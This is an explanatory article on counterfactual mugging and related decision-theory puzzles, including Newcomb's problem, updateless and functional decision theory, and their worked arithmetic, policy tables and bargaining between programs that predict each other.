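# Counterfactual mugging and its use in bargaining between programs that predict each other

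## The thought experiment and the ideas it rests on

Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. A highly skilled predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a modest payment and explains that it would have given the agent a far larger sum on heads, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay when asked. The agent must decide whether to pay, knowing that the coin landed tails. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in March 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, and writers on decision theory have since used it to distinguish rival accounts of rational choice.

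### The problem and its arithmetic

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the predictor is Omega, a stock character in such puzzles. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if you are someone who would pay after tails. Omega is perfectly honest and can work out what you would do in a situation that never arises. You heard nothing about the game until the coin had landed. You will never meet Omega again, and your choice will affect nothing else in your life.

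Authors differ on whether heads or tails leads Omega to ask for money, so it is clearer to speak of the "asking branch", where Omega asks for money, and the "reward branch", where it may pay out. "Predictor" is a better general term than "Omega", since anyone or anything that can predict better than chance what an agent would do can fill the role.

Look at the deal from before the toss. If you are going to refuse in the asking branch, no money changes hands in either branch and your expected gain is zero. If you are going to pay, you lose $100 in one branch and receive $10,000 in the other:

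0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

You make the decision after the toss, when paying costs you $100 for certain and refusing costs nothing. The arithmetic is correct both before and after the toss. The two calculations differ only in the probability of the reward branch, which was one half before the coin landed and is zero now that you have heard the result.

The argument for paying does not require a perfect Predictor. Suppose the Predictor is right about you with probability R. Before the toss, an agent that pays can expect −$50 + R × $5,000. One that refuses can expect (1 − R) × $5,000, because the Predictor will sometimes mistake it for a payer and reward it. The two are equal at R = 0.505, so the Predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for paying to have the higher expected value. The threshold is this low because the reward is a hundred times the payment. If the Predictor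 is right 90% of the time, the payer can expect $4,450 and the refuser $500.

Nesov ended his post by asking readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that it gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of worlds under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. If such events could affect Omega's coin, a real counterpart of you would exist in the reward branch, and your $100 would in effect buy that person $10,000. Many people would accept that as a reason to pay, but Nesov's assumption removes it, because practically nobody in any branch gets the $10,000. The probability of one half then describes only what you knew before you heard the result. One reply to the post concluded that Omega need not even have tossed the coin yet. It could foresee a toss a thousand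 years away and ask for the money today, and the calculation would still hold as long as the odds had been even for you. Another reply added the condition that Omega's foreknowledge of the coin must not have influenced whether it offered the deal.

Nesov's version also rules out repetition, so the prospect of future rewards can't be a reason to pay. LessWrong's reference page on the problem, also titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on these puzzles, with the argument that most people will say yes if Omega is a regular feature of their world and often asks such questions. In that world, $100 is a cheap investment in future rewards.

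Nesov also ruled out the most obvious practical remedy, precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance to an act you may not want to perform when the time comes. His example is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega ever asks you for $100 and you refuse. You would then pay Omega to avoid the larger loss, and Omega can foresee this. The contract costs you nothing as long as you keep to it. According to the reference page, people generally agree that anyone who can commit beforehand should. The dispute is over an agent that never had the chance, like Nesov's, which learns of the game and its own bad luck at the same moment.

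### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Nesov was adapting Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle that Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A Predictor has already examined you. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both.

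The puzzle divides the two leading theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory ranks each act by how well you can expect things to go given that you perform it, counting everything the act is evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference in statistical notation. The evidential theorist maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility U among cases where the agent does a, while the causal theorist maximises E(U(a)), the average utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a.

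His running example is the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking does no harm. Smokers still get cancer more often than other people, so E(U | A = a) can be lower for smoking, while E(U(a)) is higher for anyone who enjoys it. Few people think it sensible to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid a lesion they already have or lack, so the example usually counts in favour of the causal theory.

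Opinion is much more evenly split on Newcomb's problem. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates the evidential value of each choice. If the Predictor is right with probability R whichever way you choose, the value of taking one box is R × $1,000,000, and the value of taking both is $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9, these are $900,000 and $101,000. Taking one box has the higher value whenever R is above 0.5005. The causal theorist replies that the boxes are already full or empty, that your choice can't change them, and that taking both leaves you $1,000 better off in either case. Neal sides with the causal theorist for every version of the problem that someone could actually stage, and notes that 57 years of debate have brought no consensus.

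On the standard reading of their theory, evidential theorists refuse to pay Omega, even though they take one box in Newcomb's problem. Neal stresses that an evidential theorist must condition on the act together with everything else the agent knows, and in counterfactual mugging the agent knows how the coin landed. Given that knowledge, paying is evidence only of being $100 poorer. Causal theorists also refuse, because paying causes the loss of $100 and causes no gain. This agreement between two theories that disagree about Newcomb's problem is a large part of what made Nesov's problem interesting. Under a proposal called updateless decision theory, the agent does pay, because it follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

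### Who gets the money

A third puzzle, Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, helps show what is peculiar about counterfactual mugging. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert with no cash. A driver who is very good at reading people offers to take him to town for $100, payable on arrival, but will only drive someone who is going to pay. Once in town, the hitchhiker is safe whether or not he pays, so a purely causal reasoner would walk off without paying. The driver foresees this and leaves such a reasoner in the desert. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post, argues that an act can be the best one for you, selfishly, even when it can no longer cause you any benefit.

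In town, though, the hitchhiker who pays is alive because he is the kind of person who pays, and the person who takes one box usually leaves with a million dollars. Both get something for what they give up, while the person who pays Omega gets nothing. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, another LessWrong post, makes this distinction. In the first type of case, the agent does better in the situation it is actually in. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to "other possible selves" in whom the agent making the decision no longer believes. The claim that paying has the higher expected value then rests entirely on the probabilities the agent held at the start. That seems the right way to describe the difficulty, since the $4,950 is an average over two branches, and the agent who is asked to pay has since learned that the other branch didn't happen.

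The distinction is a little less sharp than it looks. A commenter under the same post suggested that possible selves collect the gains in both types of case, and that the difference lies in what happens to the self who is choosing. On this view, if the driver is infallible, a hitchhiker who was going to refuse to pay would never have reached town, so he could never be there refusing. Nesov's agent, by contrast, can refuse, and the branch in which Omega asks remains exactly as Omega described it.

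In 2007, two years before Nesov, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a similar case that he had heard from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff thought that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem and yet smoke in the lesion case, and he looked for a rule that would recommend both. His rule was to plan all your future decisions now to maximise your current expected utility, and then to stick to the plan. To illustrate it, he imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if, and only if, the traveller would have given a penny had he met a beggar instead. Under von Korff's rule, the traveller gives the penny even if he cares only about himself.

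Easwaran found this odd. Von Korff answered that if gods were the only source of food, people would notice that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread. This answer works because his traveller is on the road every day, so someone who gives pennies to beggars will sooner or later meet a god and be paid in gold. Nesov's version is harder because it has a single encounter and a deterministic coin, so the giver can't count on a later reward.

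*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game, with no gods or Omega, that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and a dollar on high ones, an average of 50 cents a game. If she hides every card, p is always one half and she loses 25 cents a game. When she holds a low card, she could still save that 25 cents by showing it, so by hiding it she gives up the money for the sake of the Alice who might have drawn a high one. The dilemma arises from Alice's own wish to keep a secret, which makes it harder to dismiss as a stranger's odd offer.

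### Games between two parties

In all these cases, one side chooses and the other only predicts. In bargaining both sides choose, so analyzing it requires a few ideas from game theory.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. For example, Alice and Bob each have $100 and a machine. If either puts $100 into their own machine, $200 comes out of the other's. They choose simultaneously. If both put their money in (cooperate), each gains $100. If both keep it (defect), neither gains or loses anything. If only one cooperates, that player loses $100 and the other gains $200. Each player is therefore $100 better off keeping their money, whatever the other does. In a one-shot game, they play once and never deal with each other again, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards.

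Mutual defection in this game is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain $100 by defecting. Von Korff believed that two players who both follow his rule, and who each know that the other does, should both cooperate. As Easwaran presented it, this works only if each player assumes that anyone else who follows the rule will make the same choice.

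In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $1,000, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* solves the game by eliminating options that a player would never have reason to take, then working out what the other player should do in response. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1 because it is better than nothing. The proposer knows this and therefore has all the bargaining power, so they offer $1 and keep $999.

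That is only one of the game's Nash equilibria. Suppose that Bob, the responder, will reject anything below $500, and that Alice knows it. Her best offer is then $500, which he accepts, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The textbook method discards this equilibrium because Bob's policy looks foolish if he ever has to act on it. If Alice did offer him $300, rejecting it would cost him $300 and gain him nothing. But he gets the $500 because he is willing to take that loss, so he profits from what he would do in a situation that does not arise, much as Nesov's payer does in the reward branch.

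Suppose a coin flip decides whether two programs play a prisoner's dilemma or divide $1,000, and each can read the other's code when they divide the money. A program can then demand a larger share if it predicts that its counterpart would have defected in the dilemma. The counterpart's share therefore depends on how it would have acted in a game that was not played, just as the Predictor's $10,000 payment depends on what the player would have done had the coin landed the other way.

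## Choosing a policy before the observation

A program can benefit from such an arrangement only if it considers the unplayed game when it chooses. Updateless decision theory describes one way to do that. Wei Dai (2009) assembled the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* from ideas circulating on LessWrong, and corrected a fault in it the following year.

### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a bit string, X, that contains all its memories and sensor data. It must return another string, Y, which is its decision. To compare Y with an alternative Z, Dai starts with the most direct consequence of returning Y instead of Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y and then run differently than it would have with Z.

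A program can also depend on S without calling it. If a second subroutine always gives the same output as S for the same input, a program that calls the second subroutine will also run differently depending on what S returns. Dai calls such effects logical consequences. They connect an agent to a Predictor, since a Predictor that works out what S would do is running a calculation whose result varies with S's output.

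Dai treats the physical world as one more program, which calls S wherever the agent makes a decision. An agent that is unsure which world it lives in has a list of candidate world programs and preferences about their execution histories, the complete records of how they run. The agent usually can't be certain how its output would affect these histories, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", an unspecified subroutine that supplies probabilities. The agent then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

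McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, turned this description into a formula. Let E stand for a set of histories, one for each world program, and U(E) for the utility of those histories. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce E if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. The algorithm returns the Y that maximises

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over every possible E. The definition doesn't explain how M arrives at its probabilities, and Dai acknowledged that reasoning under mathematical uncertainty was an open problem. The gap matters most when an uncomputed mathematical fact takes the place of the coin.

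An ordinary agent that learns X discards every world in which X doesn't happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent keeps all the worlds in the sum. In most situations the two agents act alike, which is easiest to see if you split the expected utility into two parts:

P(X) × (expected utility in worlds with X) + P(not X) × (expected utility in worlds without X)

If nothing in the worlds without X depends on what the agent does when it sees X, the second part is the same for every option. The agent can then ignore it and rank the options by the first part alone, which gives the same ranking that an ordinary agent would reach after updating.

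Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored by a logarithmic rule. The agent does best by stating the share of red among the balls still in the urn, so it begins at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after a red ball. An updateless agent can therefore still respond to evidence, as this one does to every ball it sees.

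### Running counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the second part of the sum does depend on the choice. Dai writes the problem as a short Python program that starts the agent with $100 and takes the result of the coin toss as its input. In the asking branch, the program calls S with the coin result and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". In the reward branch, the program calls the Predictor's function instead of S. That function works out what S would return in the asking branch, and the program adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100".

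Suppose the Predictor never errs and S has just received the input for the asking branch. If S returns "give $100", the agent ends with nothing in the asking branch and $10,100 in the reward branch, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 in both branches, so paying is better by $4,950 on average. The agent would have calculated the same difference before the toss, because the input only identifies which call to S it is answering. The reward branch is still part of the program, so the agent still includes it in the average.

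For a fallible Predictor, Dai requires only that choosing to pay make a favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". The margin is simple to work out. Let a be the probability that the Predictor expects payment from an agent that would pay, and b the probability that it expects payment from one that would refuse. Paying adds 0.5 × (a − b) × $10,000 to the agent's expected balance and takes away 0.5 × $100, so it is better when

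(a − b) × $10,000 > $100

So a must exceed b by more than one percentage point. If the Predictor is right with probability r about both kinds of agent, then a is r and b is 1 − r. The condition becomes (2r − 1) × $10,000 > $100, which holds when r is above the earlier threshold of 0.505.

A high success rate with payers isn't enough to make paying the better policy. A Predictor that expects nearly everyone to pay could be right about 99% of payers (a) while also expecting payment from 98.5% of refusers (b). The gap between a and b is then half a percentage point, so an agent that follows Dai's rule keeps its $100.

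The threshold also depends on the stakes, since in general r must exceed 1/2 + payment / (2 × reward). *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post that reviews the theory's history, uses a payment of $10 and a reward of $100, which raises the threshold to 0.55. If the payment and the reward were equal, the payer would only break even on average, even with a perfect Predictor. These calculations use Dai's assumption that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. An agent that would be badly hurt by losing $100 would need a larger reward or a more accurate Predictor.

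### From single outputs to whole policies

The 2009 rule chooses an output only for the input that has arrived. Dai had assumed that choosing each output this way would give an agent the best overall pattern of behaviour. After finding an apparent counterexample, Dai published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, in February 2010.

Dai restates the counterexample in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, a collection of old mailing-list posts. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters, and nothing otherwise.

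Under the 2009 rule, copy 1 compares A with B and finds no reason to prefer either, because the value of each depends on what the same code returns for the input "2". Copy 2 is in the same position. If the code settles ties by taking the first option, both copies choose A and get nothing. They need a rule such as "A for number 1, B for number 2", but an agent that considers only its own output never evaluates a rule of that form.

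Dai's correction, known as UDT1.1, has the agent choose such a rule first. Let f be a mapping that assigns an output to every possible input, and let M(f, E) be the probability of the histories E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping f* that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then, on receiving X, returns f*(X). A mapping of this kind is a policy. The two copies have four policies to compare, and two of them earn $10 for each copy. Those two are tied as well, but both copies run the same calculation over the same list and settle the tie in the same way. They arrive at one policy, and each copy then looks up the entry for its own number. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers f* need never calculate an expected utility again.

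In counterfactual mugging, the agent makes a decision at only one input, so its only policies are to pay when asked or to refuse. An agent that follows either version of Dai's theory therefore pays, as does one that follows cohesive decision theory, a similar proposal by the philosopher Christopher Meacham.

A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the same idea from the designer's side. Suppose the agent's creator had had enough time and computing power to fill in a table with the best output for every input the agent might receive. The agent should return the output that table would have listed for the input it actually receives. In counterfactual mugging, that output would be "give $100", because the creator would have chosen it before the coin toss. Another reader suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory.

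The formula defines the best policy, but an agent could build the table and search it directly only in very small problems. *UDT1.01* estimates the number of policies for an agent that receives one observation and takes one action at each step. With two possible observations, two possible actions and ten steps, the agent might have to act at 1,023 different points, so there are 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, or roughly 10 to the power of 308. No shortcut works in every case, because an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all the others. The formula also assumes that the agent knows from the start what might be predicting it, and how well.

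Dai found another limitation in April 2010. A rule that ranks policies only by their outputs can't account for how quickly an agent reaches them. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates you for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation reaches that answer in time. You have 10^200 steps for the real decision. If you use them all, you may choose one box and still find it empty, because the simulation stopped before reaching that answer.

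### The card game as a choice among four policies

Scott Garrabrant's card game, which appeared earlier with Alice and Bob as the players, gives the agent two inputs to plan for, a low card and a high one. Alice loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that her card is high, and she has four policies:

| With a low card | With a high card | Bob's p for a low card | Bob's p for a high card | Average loss |
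|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | Show | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Show | Hide | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Hide | Show | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Hide | Hide | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.25 |

Only the last policy leaves Bob uncertain. It halves her average loss because the penalty is p squared, so a guess of one half costs her only a quarter of a dollar.

Alice gets part of the benefit if she hides low cards only some of the time. Suppose she always hides a high card and hides a low one with probability h. When Bob sees a hidden card, he states 1/(1 + h), and Alice's average loss is 0.5/(1 + h) dollars. This loss falls from 50 cents when she never hides a low card to 25 cents when she always does.

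The game also shows why choosing one output at a time can fail. *UDT1.01* compares the versions of an agent in different situations to players with the same goal, and notes that even these players can be in a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another outcome. Showing the card whether it is high or low is an example. Alice's average loss is then 50 cents, and it stays the same if she hides only a high card or only a low one. Hiding both would cut it in half. An agent that considers each card separately may therefore go on showing both, while an agent that compares all four rows of the table will hide both.

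If Alice looks at a low card and then updates, she shows it, because she no longer counts what she would lose under the same policy with a high card. A contributor to *Is EDT correct*, a LessWrong discussion of evidential decision theory, expects an evidential agent to do the same even with the "tickle defence". Evidential theorists use that defence in the smoking lesion case, where they argue that someone who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. This kind of self-knowledge doesn't help Alice, because she isn't missing any information about herself or her card.

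Garrabrant plays party games on the same principle, according to *UDT1.01*. In *One Night Ultimate Werewolf*, where players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, he refuses to say which team he is on. If he were the werewolf, players good at spotting lies could learn something from his denial. Staying silent only when he was the werewolf would also give him away, so he stays silent even when he has nothing to hide.

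### Whether to update, and what depends on the choice

Updateless decision theory differs from causal decision theory in two ways. It still considers branches that the agent has ruled out, and it treats a prediction as depending on the agent's output even when the output doesn't cause the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that an agent can adopt either feature without the other.

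In a causal graph, each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised causal graph adds a second node for each variable, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. For a decision, the second node is the agent's decision rule. When there is only one decision, this rule is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the Predictor bases its prediction on how the agent decides.

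An updateful theory compares actions given what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory compares decision rules without conditioning on the observation. Theories also differ over what it means to suppose that the agent chooses a particular option. Evidential theories treat the choice as evidence, causal theories treat it as an outside intervention on a physical variable, and functional theories treat it as an intervention on a logical variable, such as what a piece of code returns wherever it is run. Combining these two distinctions gives six possible theories.

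In counterfactual mugging, agents following any of the three updateful theories refuse to pay. Evidential and causal agents refuse for the reasons already given. A functional agent recognises that the Predictor's forecast varies with its own output, but the forecast affects the money only in the reward branch, which now has probability zero. So for this agent too, paying would only lose $100.

That last calculation also explains why an agent following timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed before Dai's proposal, refuses to pay. The theory treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation that the Predictor may also be running, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. However, the agent evaluates its options using everything it has observed so far. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no published updateful version of functional decision theory, but timeless decision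 theory, as people usually describe it, is very close to one.

The table below shows what each of the six theories recommends in three problems that MacDermott and colleagues analyse. The last column applies their formulas to counterfactual mugging with a reliable Predictor. In transparent Newcomb, you can see into both boxes, and the Predictor has put the million in one of them only if it expects you to take just that box when you see it full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, your opponent runs the same source code as you.

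| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateful causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect | Pay |
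| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

The results for transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging follow the same pattern because seeing the money or hearing the result of the coin toss gives the agent a bad reason to feel that the matter is closed. In transparent Newcomb with a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, an updateful agent can expect $11,000, while an agent that committed beforehand to taking only the full box could expect $990,010. An agent that chooses a policy but still conditions on what it has seen can't expect the larger sum. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, an agent that compares "pay when asked" with "refuse when asked" only within the branch where it is asked will find that the first policy costs $100 and the second costs nothing.

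The twin prisoner's dilemma involves no observation, so only the notion of dependence matters there. An updateless causal agent defects because physically changing its own decision rule would not change its twin's. For the same reason, its "pay" in the last column depends on how the Predictor works. If the Predictor examines the agent's rule, changing the rule changes the forecast, and the agent pays. But if the Predictor runs a separate copy of the agent's code, the agent may regard that copy as another twin, unaffected by changes to its own rule, and refuse to pay.

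Some puzzles about prediction contradict themselves, and MacDermott and colleagues explain how to avoid this. Suppose a Predictor fills a transparent box with a million exactly when it expects you to take only that box, and you have decided to take only that box if and only if it is empty. Whatever the Predictor forecasts will be wrong, which contradicts the puzzle's premise that it is reliable. The puzzle becomes consistent if the Predictor instead forecasts your response to one particular observation, such as a full box. Nesov's problem already has this form. The Predictor forecasts what you would do if it asked you to pay, and the coin alone determines whether it asks, so no policy can make the problem inconsistent.

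### Functional decision theory

The bottom row of the table is functional decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would bring about the best result. They compare the agent and the Predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 if they work properly, even though neither affects the other. An agent that imagines its function returning a different answer should therefore imagine the Predictor's forecast changing too.

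A lesion doesn't calculate what anyone is going to do, so the agent should imagine it staying the same. The functional agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion case, the two answers von Korff had wanted a single rule to give.

Yudkowsky and Soares define causal and functional decision theory with nearly identical equations. A causal agent conditions on its observation, whereas a functional agent uses the observation to change the variable on which it intervenes. When the Predictor asks for $100, the functional agent considers different values for "what my function returns when asked" and leaves the coin at even odds, so it counts the reward branch and pays. Their main equation selects an action for the current observation, as Dai's 2009 rule does, but in a footnote they say they prefer a version that selects whole policies. The difference matters only in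 certain dilemmas with several agents, so it doesn't affect Nesov's problem.

The main difficulty is defining what it means for something to depend on a function's output. A function that returns "pay" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so imagining that it returns "refuse" means imagining a mathematical impossibility. People can reason about such things, for instance when they consider what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for determining from observation which facts depend on a function's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

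MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. It needs only correlations, which an agent can learn by watching similar agents, and the two seem to differ only in cases that philosophers regard as poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. MacDermott and colleagues believe Dai intended his own theory to be evidential, but they prefer to class it with functional decision theory because both seem intended to capture the same notion of dependence. The choice between these readings doesn't affect counterfactual mugging, since an agent following either version pays.

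### A program that chooses policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., May 2026) described a working program that selects policies in Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't model their environment exactly. An ordinary agent would average over all its hypotheses, but an infra-Bayesian agent may leave some of them without probabilities and judge each policy by its expected result under the least favourable one.

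In the experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of taking only the opaque box. A Predictor with accuracy α then read this policy and predicted one box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect Predictor expects one box as often as the agent takes it, while the predictions of a Predictor with an accuracy of one half don't depend on the policy. The agent's expected reward is 10q + (1 − p) dollars. Raising p increases this reward when (2α − 1) × $10 is more than $1, so the agent should always take one box if α is above 0.55 and always take both if α is below 0.55. The threshold is the same in counterfactual mugging with a $10 payment and a $100 reward, because in both problems the agent gives up a tenth of what a favourable prediction is worth.

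Aryal and colleagues ran the program at a range of accuracies and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The program consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. At 90% accuracy, the formula gives $9 for taking one box and $2 for taking both.

The researchers gave the program the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, and it compared a grid of candidate policies. Because the environment was fully specified, the program had only one hypothesis to consider, so the worst case and the ordinary expected value were the same. The result shows that a program will take one box when it should if it scores policies and includes the Predictor's response in the score.

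The program's choice of one box in Newcomb's problem is not evidence that it would pay in counterfactual mugging, because the Newcomb agent chooses before it observes anything. Updateful and updateless agents can therefore reach the same answer, and an ordinary evidential agent also takes one box. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the agent must choose after hearing that it cannot get the reward. The infra-Bayesian update rule seems suited to this problem because it carries forward the value of branches that an observation has ruled out. But Aryal and colleagues point out that the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when the agent has a single exact hypothesis, and an agent that updates in the ordinary way keeps its $100.

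## Should you pay once you know the coin has gone against you?

An updateless agent pays the Predictor, while an updateful agent refuses. People who agree on this and on the arithmetic still disagree about which agent is reasonable.

### A commitment you never made

The usual argument for paying is that if someone had explained the game to you before the toss and offered you a way to bind yourself, you would have committed to paying, since that was worth $4,950 on average. Your goals haven't changed since then. You have learned how the coin landed, but you knew it might land this way and would have planned to pay if it did, so you should pay now.

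The reply is that you made no such plan. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box as though they had committed to it usually find that the Predictor foresaw this and left them the million. In the asking branch, people who act as though they never committed to paying turn out not to have committed, and they keep $100. Pointing again to the $4,950 doesn't help, because the dispute is about whether the reward branch should still count.

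Defenders of paying can make the same complaint, since refusing looks better only if you have already decided to count only the branch where you are asked to pay. They add that people think about decision theory to prepare for situations they haven't met, when the coin could still land either way. This is a good reason to want your future self to pay, but a weaker reason to pay if you have never considered the matter and have just heard the result, as in Nesov's version.

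An everyday case seems to favour paying, but most of its appeal seems to come from the friendship and debt involved. A company is selling lottery tickets door to door for $100 each. Only two are left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. It is natural to feel that you owe Bob $100, although you agreed to nothing and the ticket is worthless. But Bob spent money on your behalf, and you will go on living next door to him. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, your chance of a prize also did not depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

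Some people would pay because they might be inside the Predictor's forecast. Suppose the Predictor works by running a simulation of you, detailed enough to have your experiences, in which it asks for $100. The simulated person also hears that the coin went the wrong way, so hearing this doesn't tell you which of the two you are. Let s be the probability that you are the simulation and that the real coin has landed on the reward side. Paying is then better when

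s × $10,000 > (1 − s) × $100

which holds if s is above 1/101, or just under 1%. Even an updateful agent can accept this argument, provided that it cares about the person outside the simulation. However, it works by removing your knowledge that the coin has gone against you. A Predictor that forecasts your answer from your published opinions on decision theory gives you no such doubt.

You might also pay because you aren't sure which side is right. If you give probability q to the view that the average over both branches is what matters, you might compare q × $4,950 with (1 − q) × $100, and pay if q is above about 2%. That may be sensible advice for someone who meets the Predictor, but it doesn't help settle which view is correct, and it assumes that a dollar matters equally under both views.

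It is easy to be generous with a sum as small as $100. One opponent of paying asks what you would do if the Predictor wanted to cut off your hand, and would have saved your life in the reward branch. A defender answers that if somebody would risk great harm to save your life, trusting you to do the same, you might well give up a hand to save theirs. But the other person in that analogy exists and benefits from your sacrifice.

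### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Before the toss, an updateful agent that expects to meet the Predictor can work out that an agent that pays will do better by $4,950 on average. If it can rewrite its own decision procedure, it will do so to make sure that it later pays. Defenders of paying think it counts against a theory if following it would lead an agent to abandon it.

If an agent can change its own decision procedure, the one it adopts will depend on the one it starts with. A causal agent considers only what the change would cause, so it commits to paying Predictors who examine it after the change and refusing those who made their forecasts before it. An evidential agent also treats the change as evidence about earlier forecasts, so it has a reason to commit to paying in both cases.

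Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes this test precise, building on a question Brian Skyrms raised in 1982. Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options. A theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. The test excludes agents who expect to forget things, change their values or stray from the theory, since any theory might recommend that they adopt a different rule.

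Evidential decision theory still fails in transparent Newcomb, where its followers take both boxes although the theory ranks a strategy of taking one box far higher. It fails the same way in counterfactual mugging, which isn't among Meacham's examples. Before the toss, the theory ranks a strategy of paying above one of refusing, but its followers refuse once they see that the coin has gone against them. Causal decision theory also fails this way if the Predictor hasn't yet made its forecast when the strategies are ranked.

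Meacham's example for causal theory is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the next a quarter and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Accepting each piece leaves her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would take the first hundred and stop.

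Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who presented the case in 2004, blamed the result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on her theory. Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle would also excuse refusing to pay the Predictor. An updateful agent would have bound itself given the chance, so its poor average would be due to its circumstances.

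Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Success in that problem doesn't excuse failure in the original one. Similarly, a man might have to go to Damascus or Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting there. Tossing a coin that Death could not predict would give him an even chance of survival, but that doesn't help him if he has no coin.

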